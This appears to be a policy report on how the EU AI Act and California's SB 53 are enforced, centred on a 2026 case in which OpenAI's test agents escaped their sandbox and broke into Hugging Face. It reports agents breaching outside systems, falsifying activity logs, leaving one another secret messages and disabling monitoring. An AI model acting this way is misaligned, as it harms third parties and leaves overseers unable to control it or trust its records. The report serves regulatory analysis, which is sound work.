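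Secondments, in which another organization lends the regulator staff, avoid some of the delay in hiring. The European Banking Authority has around 20 experts on loan from national authorities. But national authorities have few AI experts to lend. In PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, described most member states as "almost broke" and said they were losing AI talent to companies. Developers have the experts, but those experts would return to the companies they had helped supervise. Universities are a better source if the regulator checks whether a developer funds the academic's research.

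Governments can also share the work of testing. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common evaluation methods. If one institute designs a good test for hacking ability, the others can use it. Sharing results is harder than sharing methods. A developer that gives CAISI access voluntarily may insist on confidentiality, which could stop a European official from using the findings as evidence. Politics could also end cooperation, since the Trump administration opposes much of the EU's regulation of American technology companies. A regulator that uses the shared method to run the test itself avoids both problems, but it needs its own access to the model. A flaw in a shared test would also mislead every government that used it.

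Regulators can also pay outside evaluators. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model, and it has a scientific panel of 60 to advise it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that California's governor asked state agencies to recommend how the law could require outside safety evaluators at AI companies. Christoph points out that few evaluators have the skills to assess a frontier model. Some also depend on developers for work or access, which makes it harder to find one without a conflict of interest.

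Contractors can't replace a regulator's own experts or its legal powers. Its staff still have to choose what to test and notice when a contractor's report is poor. Hiring more contractors also wouldn't have solved the AI Office's problems with access to models. The Next Web reported that, in the months before August 2026, the office and its external evaluators both struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

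Moving enforcement to a new agency probably wouldn't help much either. The think tank Bruegel (2026) recommended an independent EU agency to enforce the Digital Services Act, but found that a separate enforcer may not suit the AI Act for now. A new agency would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

### Could a small team be enough?

Since only about a dozen companies matter most, a few experts with strong powers might be able to supervise them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The office can order a company to produce documents and explain its tests, which makes this easier. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,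 whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules. The office sent its first formal questions less than four weeks after it gained these powers.

Writing the questions takes much less work than assessing the answers. The Next Web lists four main risks for the office to cover: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If the 38 people in the safety team split evenly among these risks, each risk gets about nine people. If a dozen developers each release three important models a year, each group has 36 models to assess. Each model would then get about three months of one person's time, or six weeks if half of everyone's time goes to management, meetings and building new tests.

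Six weeks is probably enough for an expert to study a developer's safety report on one risk and repeat some of the tests. On these assumptions, the AI Office could handle routine supervision of the leading developers with its current staff, so the case for 160 people is weaker than the bank comparison makes it look.

The calculation assumes that work arrives evenly and companies cooperate. Several developers may release models in the same month, and a serious incident can occupy the team for weeks. If a company contests a fine, the experts who know the case best will have to help lawyers defend it, possibly for years, as happened with the largest privacy fines in Ireland. Pour Demain's target makes more sense as a reserve for busy periods than as the number needed in a quiet month.

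A small team also has to neglect some risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against putting all enforcement resources into cyberattacks and loss of control just because they make headlines. If half the staff assigned to manipulation moved to cyberattacks after an incident, each manipulation review would get about three weeks instead of six. That may be the right choice for a month or two but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

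The case for a small team is much weaker in California, where SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model. If an expert at the Office of Emergency Services suspects that a developer's biological-weapons test was too easy, the office cannot run a harder one under the act. With ten more experts, the office would spot more weak tests but would still depend on the developer to run better ones.

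## What happened when California's law met its first serious incidents?

Because California can't test models under SB 53, it depends on developers to keep the promises in their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents. Both duties came into question in the act's first seven months. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its framework, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The state has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but it based the case on much older laws.

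### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles dangerous abilities. A few days later the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework promised at that level. The allegation concerned safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, rather than misuse by customers.

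OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones. A spokesperson told the magazine Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has announced no case over the release.

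In this case, a published commitment could have delayed a product. SB 53 doesn't settle who decides what an unclear framework means. If the developer's later explanation is decisive, the framework binds the developer only as far as it chooses. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could treat a framework the same way. OpenAI would answer that the state shouldn't punish a company for how it read a text that reasonable people understand differently. Courts take that argument seriously when penalties are at stake.

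OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the unclear passage in its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This also limits what the state could gain by winning such a case, because the company could pay the penalty, weaken the passage and lawfully release its next model under the new terms.

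### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

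Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Nobody reported an injury.

The 15-day reporting duty in SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident.

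| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July break-in | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The known damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
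| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents falsified some of their activity logs while OpenAI was evaluating them | Arguable |

The third kind comes closest to describing what happened, and the event fell outside it only because no one was injured. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's network and one patient had been hurt because a machine stopped working, OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days. Its failure to contain the agents would have been the same in both cases, so the duty to report depended on which target they chose.

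The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The act's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it more broadly, as expressly excluding the sort of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, which doesn't obviously include misleading the people running the test. Evaluators at METR, a research non-profit, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the usual protections to see how far its models would go, so it was testing for bad behaviour of any kind, but the state's reading seems at least as good.

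Even without the exclusion, the state would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no human ordered, which is some evidence of such a risk. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls. But the damage was small, and the agents seem to have been trying to get a better result on a test. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception meets the standard, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power to settle that question for everyone by regulation.

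A later disclosure raises the same problem outside a test. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply to agents doing ordinary work. Whether the company also sent the state an incident report is confidential.

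### The hearing on August 10

Two committees of the California State Assembly had already planned a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. By the time they met on August 10, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, records testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

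Jonathan Snow, the emergency office's deputy director for homeland security, said the office had opened a secure portal for reports under SB 53. But he acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". Since then, he said, his staff had briefed frontier developers on their duties under the act and were setting up standard operating procedures for handling reports. By then the act had been in force for more than seven months. Without a serious report, the office had no chance to test its procedures, but it could have written them and briefed a handful of companies before the act took effect in January.

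Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She later asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Without saying yes or no, he answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold.

Anyone can look up a developer's framework on its website, so her doubt can't apply to the whole act. But incident reports are confidential, so even the chair of the responsible committee couldn't tell whether companies were filing them as required.

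The people at the hearing did not agree on what the act requires. Bauer-Kahan said loss of control must be reported only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but under the act a single injury is enough. The committees' background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarizes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. This summary omits deception of the developer, the only category that might have applied. Snow didn't mention deception either, and he did not explain why he concluded that the threshold had not been met.

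OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, was more cautious than the state official who had already accepted that the event was not reportable. Lindsay said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the company was still investigating. He works on security, so OpenAI's lawyers may already have reached a view. But if the duty to report had applied, and OpenAI had discovered the incident by July 21, its report would have been due by August 5.

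Kyla Guru of Anthropic pointed to another gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents only when they involve frontier models. Under the act, a developer wouldn't have to report serious harm done by a smaller model. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models got into real organizations' systems. One case involved a non-frontier model, and Guru suggested that legislators consider whether the compute threshold was too high.

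Bauer-Kahan concluded that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably help the state more than anything it would receive under SB 53. She was right about the July break-in, since the act had produced no public information about it. But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides how much to disclose. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research group that OpenAI invited in, could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered.

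### The vetoed bill and the calls for amendment

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general rule, because AI companies suffer phishing and stolen passwords like other companies, and an office with few specialists would be overwhelmed by such reports. The defence is weaker in this case because Snow had told legislators that these incidents differed from the ones his office usually briefs them on, as there was no human attacker.

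Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and that the new act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Snow made a similar point at the hearing. But legislators must pass a new statute to update the act, so the definition of "critical safety incident", which proved too narrow in July 2026, will stay in force until they replace it.

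State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and its list of ways this could happen included a model acting on its own, without a user's request. The definition required no injury and contained no exception for evaluations. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General. Wiener's claim is probably right, though OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a risk without increasing it.

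Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and had an interest in showing that his original bill was better. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. A report comes after an incident, and OpenAI can only report what it notices. The state alleges that in the weeks before July, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped from their testing environment. If OpenAI had recognized those earlier escapes, a report under SB 1047 might have warned the Attorney General in time to ask questions. If it missed them, the duty to report would have made no difference, and the bill's yearly outside audits would have been more useful. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that audits and an obligation to take additional measures could have helped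 prevent such incidents. An auditor who visited in the spring might have found the weak monitoring.

On August 22, OpenAI also called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the act before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At the hearing, Lindsay had already said that governments should set "clear and enforceable requirements" for developers of the most capable models, including a duty to report serious safety incidents.

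OpenAI had reasons to request an amendment other than a change of mind. An amendment would also bind its competitors, and a developer that expects an investigation benefits from looking cooperative. Still, the request makes it harder for other companies to argue that wider reporting would be unworkable. OpenAI made it about three months before the state put forward its own proposals in November 2026. Neither the request nor the proposals could change what the law had required OpenAI to report in July.

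### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in early September. He already had some influence over the company. When he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. On September 30 his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that the office can make before suing. On November 16 he sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

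The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a large number of people. The caption does not cite SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims.

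SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute, so the state could use a violation of SB 53 to help prove its first claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies are part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. But the framework concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had shown in February how it would defend an unclear passage. A claim that the company misled the public avoids both problems, which may be why the state leads with it.

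Bonta's central argument is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, left out or removed protections while testing them, and assured the public that it strictly controlled those tests. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

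This argument makes it less important to decide who should be liable for a break-in that nobody directed, a question Bauer-Kahan had raised in August. Breaking into a computer is a crime when a person does it knowingly, but these agents acted without direction. For most of his case, Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. He can focus on what people at the company decided and said. To show that a statement was fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law, for example, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public.

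The investigation also produced information that SB 53 had not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. These incidents were not necessarily all cyberattacks, since an agent can escape its limits without harming anyone, but some were serious. Bonta alleges that agents got into databases of widely used code and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that they obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

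A subpoena does not guarantee full answers. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, alleging that it handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. When Bonta announced the subpoena, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would provide information about the incident and the steps it had taken in response.

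The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the alleged nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that this would require installing monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also asks the court to make OpenAI return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations.

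Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals. His objection to being singled out is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and a company that searches its logs and reports what it finds gives prosecutors more evidence. But Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's statements about its own testing could also still be inaccurate even if other companies had similar failures.

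No court has ruled on the allegations, and the outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. Californian local governments sued lead paint makers for nuisance in 2000. They won, and an appeals court upheld much of the judgment in 2017, but the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a similar case over opioid marketing. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organizations, which could sue for themselves. Bonta argues that any computer connected to the internet could be the next target, so the danger is to the public.

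### What the older laws could reach

Neither of the older laws requires an injury, which is the simplest reason Bonta could use them after the emergency office had concluded that SB 53's incident duty did not apply. The Unfair Competition Law covers a company's statements and practices whether or not anyone was hurt, and nuisance law can apply to a continuing danger before the worst harm occurs. Both also apply to models of any size, so they would cover the smaller Anthropic model that Guru described. A state can use laws of this kind without an AI safety act. Pennsylvania, which has no frontier AI law, joined 15 states that demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

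A court can also use the older laws to change how a company tests its models. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can win only a penalty, and the developer may then continue the same tests. In the current case a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents properly and punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. The judge would first have to decide what proper monitoring is, with help from expert witnesses hired by each side. The European Commission, which has taken up the same events under the AI Act, has its own specialists for such questions.

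The Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas also comes from general state law, and he could use it to investigate a suspected violation of SB 53. In July, however, he had no clear violation of that act to investigate. Misleading statements were a broader subject for investigation, and his questions then revealed the figure of more than 80 incidents.

SB 53 may still help him prove his case. It requires large developers to publish their safety commitments, which the state can then compare with internal records. Before the act, a cautious company could have avoided the risk of making a misleading safety promise by making none. A large frontier developer no longer has that choice, although it can still keep its promises vague.

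General law is a poor substitute for early warning, however. The state sued four months after the break-in, and it knew about the break-in only because Hugging Face had caught the agents and both companies had disclosed it. A lawsuit about past conduct does not oblige other developers to report incidents to the emergency office. If another company's agents broke into a business without injuring anyone, SB 53 would probably still let that company decide whether to tell California.

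## How does the European Union enforce its rules on the largest models?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model and order changes without waiting for a developer to report an incident or going to court first. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a company that refuses. The first serious case for its AI Office involves the break-in at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, along with three break-ins by Anthropic's models. The case may depend on whether the Act covers a company's internal tests.

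### From a conversation to a fine

Four articles of the Act set out these powers. *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations of a model, *Article 93* orders to change or withdraw a model, and Article 101 fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed procedures and sets out many of a company's rights.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What the company can do |
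|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (optional) | Discuss the company's tests and safeguards before it makes a formal demand | Offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand any information it needs to assess compliance | Learn the legal basis, purpose and deadline; ask for more time; answer through lawyers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | Receive written reasons; object to an expert who isn't independent |
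| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Offer commitments in a dialogue, if the office opens one |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Read the findings and evidence; reply; ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine |

The Commission can make a formal request without holding the dialogue first. An evaluation is harder to start. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that the company's information is insufficient. It can investigate a systemic risk without that finding, and may do so in response to a "qualified alert" from the Commission's Scientific Panel. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

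Once an evaluation begins, the Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and the servers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

A legal right to access a model may still not be enough. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the problem could return. If American law forbade a company to share a model, the Commission would find it hard to justify fining it for refusing.

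Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation. It can order safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A company that blocked the evaluation could therefore also block the order for safeguards.

A company can sometimes avoid an order by offering commitments. Christoph explains that the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act, much as it does in competition cases. This is faster than litigation, but it leaves open whether the company broke the law.

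The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence points to a violation at first sight. Under the procedural rules, one such measure is keeping a model off the market. That would not help with an accident during internal testing, because the model isn't on the market yet. The Commission would have to design a different order and might have to defend it in court.

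Before the Commission fines a company, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can't see the Commission's file until the findings arrive, and then it receives the documents they cite, with confidential information blacked out. Outside lawyers and experts whom the company names in advance can normally read the full versions.

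The procedural rules give the Commission no deadline for finishing an investigation. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. A company therefore can't escape a fine just by answering slowly, but the public may wait years for a result.

### Fines for withholding evidence

The Commission can fine a company for refusing to provide information or model access even if it never proves that the company broke a safety rule. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the developer released the model without safeguards. The test results would be the main evidence, so if the Commission could fine only the unsafe release, the developer would do best to withhold them.

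A lower maximum fine for withholding information could encourage developers to hide evidence of a violation. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 has a single ceiling for every violation. With two ceilings, a developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk €200 million by hiding test results that reveal a violation and €600 million by handing them over. A single ceiling makes the maximum the same in both cases. The Commission must still match each fine to the gravity and duration of the violation, so a company that sends one document late is unlikely to pay anything near the maximum.

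The Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company remains responsible even when its lawyers wrote the answer. The Commission can impose the fine itself, whereas California's Attorney General, who has accused OpenAI of stonewalling his subpoena, would normally have to ask a judge to enforce it.

### The year without enforcement

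For a year, providers had duties that the Commission couldn't yet enforce. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely partly on alerts from the Scientific Panel during that year. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's appointment only on June 1, 2026, so the panel had no members for ten of the twelve months.

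That year, companies did have a detailed guide to their duties, the voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares. Meta refused, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but the Commission supervises it differently. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more requests and supply more detail. A signatory can point to the code's methods, while Meta, which didn't sign, has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. That could help a signatory that mostly kept its commitments, but one that ignored a specific commitment would find it harder to argue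 that the law was unclear.

Although OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code, they are the first developers known to face possible formal proceedings under these rules.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that on July 31, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said they were discussing the hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both briefed them.

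The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

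Those first requests also went to other companies. Virkkunen said about ten developers of the most advanced models, including some in China, had received the security questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent them guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. By asking all of them, the office can compare each developer's precautions with its competitors', which could help it argue that a company was negligent.

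The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* notes that on October 9 the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and that their replies arrived on November 24. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

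On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described the proceedings as planned.

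Formal proceedings, which are aimed at a possible fine, are a separate step from the October requests that some news reports had called an investigation. Opening them would add little to the Commission's ability to gather evidence, because it can already demand information and test models. It would also make the matter harder to drop quietly, because the Commission must adopt a decision to close proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine.

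The Commission also has to show that each company acted intentionally or negligently. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet because Irregular, a company that helped with its tests, made a configuration mistake. Anthropic could blame Irregular, and the Commission would then have to show that Anthropic itself should have checked the setup. If OpenAI removed protections during its own tests, as California alleges, it can't blame an outside partner in the same way.

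Opening the cases would provoke a political backlash. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, Soares reported.

### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, because both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) also quotes Recital 97, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law. Under that recital, the definition of a general-purpose model should not include models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and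 development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The companies' best argument is that a model isn't placed on the market when it escapes. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a test environment. The Act is largely based on product safety law, under which a carmaker can crash a prototype on its own track without first meeting the rules for cars on sale. Companies might also run fewer dangerous but useful tests if regulators could fine them for what went wrong.

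Some of the Act's supporters agree with this reading. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, complained that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", The New Indian Express reported.

The Commission rejects that claim. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company's loss of control affected the EU's internal market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. This rule would be sensible, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The main exemption depends on whether a company has put a model on the market, regardless of any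 damage in Europe.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing those models as well as selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic already supply such models in Europe, so the article binds them. If the exemption covered everything before a release, the reference to development would have little effect. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

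The companies could reply that Article 55 covers only dangers that development builds into a product, such as knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. A developer would then have to deal with those dangers before selling the model, but the Act wouldn't regulate how it runs its laboratory. A court could accept either interpretation. The Commission's is somewhat stronger, because an agent that breaks into other companies' systems during development is an obvious example of a risk from development.

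The Commission could also bring a narrower case limited to released models, because the exemption in Recital 97 ends when a company puts a model on the market. Officials could ask whether OpenAI considered the July escape in its risk assessment for the next model it released. They could also check whether any model involved was already on the market during the tests, which would make the exemption difficult to use. This case would have a better chance in court, but it would not settle how the rules treat internal testing.

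Another problem is that the break-in happened in July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the EU cannot punish it under a power that began afterwards. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that the company's precautions were still inadequate after August 2.

### Grok and the Digital Services Act

Before its AI Act powers began, the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, against an AI product. That law requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reported.

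California's Attorney General also used older laws against OpenAI, because SB 53, though in force, didn't clearly cover the break-in. The Commission, by contrast, would have had to wait seven months before it could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act also allows larger fines, up to 6% of turnover, and the Commission had been enforcing it against large platforms since 2023.

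The Digital Services Act helped because Grok was part of X. Legislators later banned such image generators directly through the AI Omnibus, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission far less power over a developer without a very large platform or search engine, and a break-in at Hugging Face has little to do with content that users see online.

Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early proceedings under the older Digital Services Act led to a fine within the first year. But he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw formal requests and preliminary findings. If he is right, the AI Office's questions to ten developers may influence their behaviour before any case against OpenAI or Anthropic is finished.

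### Watching agents after release

Critics often say the AI Act depends too much on documents that companies prepare before release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes officials can define a system's limits when a company deploys it, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. Agents fit none of these assumptions well because they choose their own steps and use outside tools over long periods.

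Gardhouse and colleagues use a vending machine to illustrate the problem. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where it lost money and at one point offered to deliver products in person. A later version with better oversight did much better there. When the Wall Street Journal tried the same system at its headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A regulator who had read only the results from Anthropic's office would have had a poor idea of what would happen at the newspaper.

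Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company may build the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may give the agent access to its bank account. The developer knows the most about the model's weaknesses but may not know that the agent has access to the account. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents worsen these information gaps, and that occasional checks by regulators are a poor way to oversee systems that act continuously.

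The criticism fits the Act's rules for high-risk systems better than its rules for the largest models. Providers of those models must report serious incidents, and the Commission can test a model at any time after its release. The code of practice also requires more protection against misuse than the Act itself does. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has created secure channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on someone else's model. The office may therefore hear about problems that a developer has not disclosed.

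But even these powers take longer to use than an AI agent takes to carry out an attack. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days. The companies replied to the Commission about six weeks after Virkkunen discussed the requests in public, and the Commission was still reading the replies in December.

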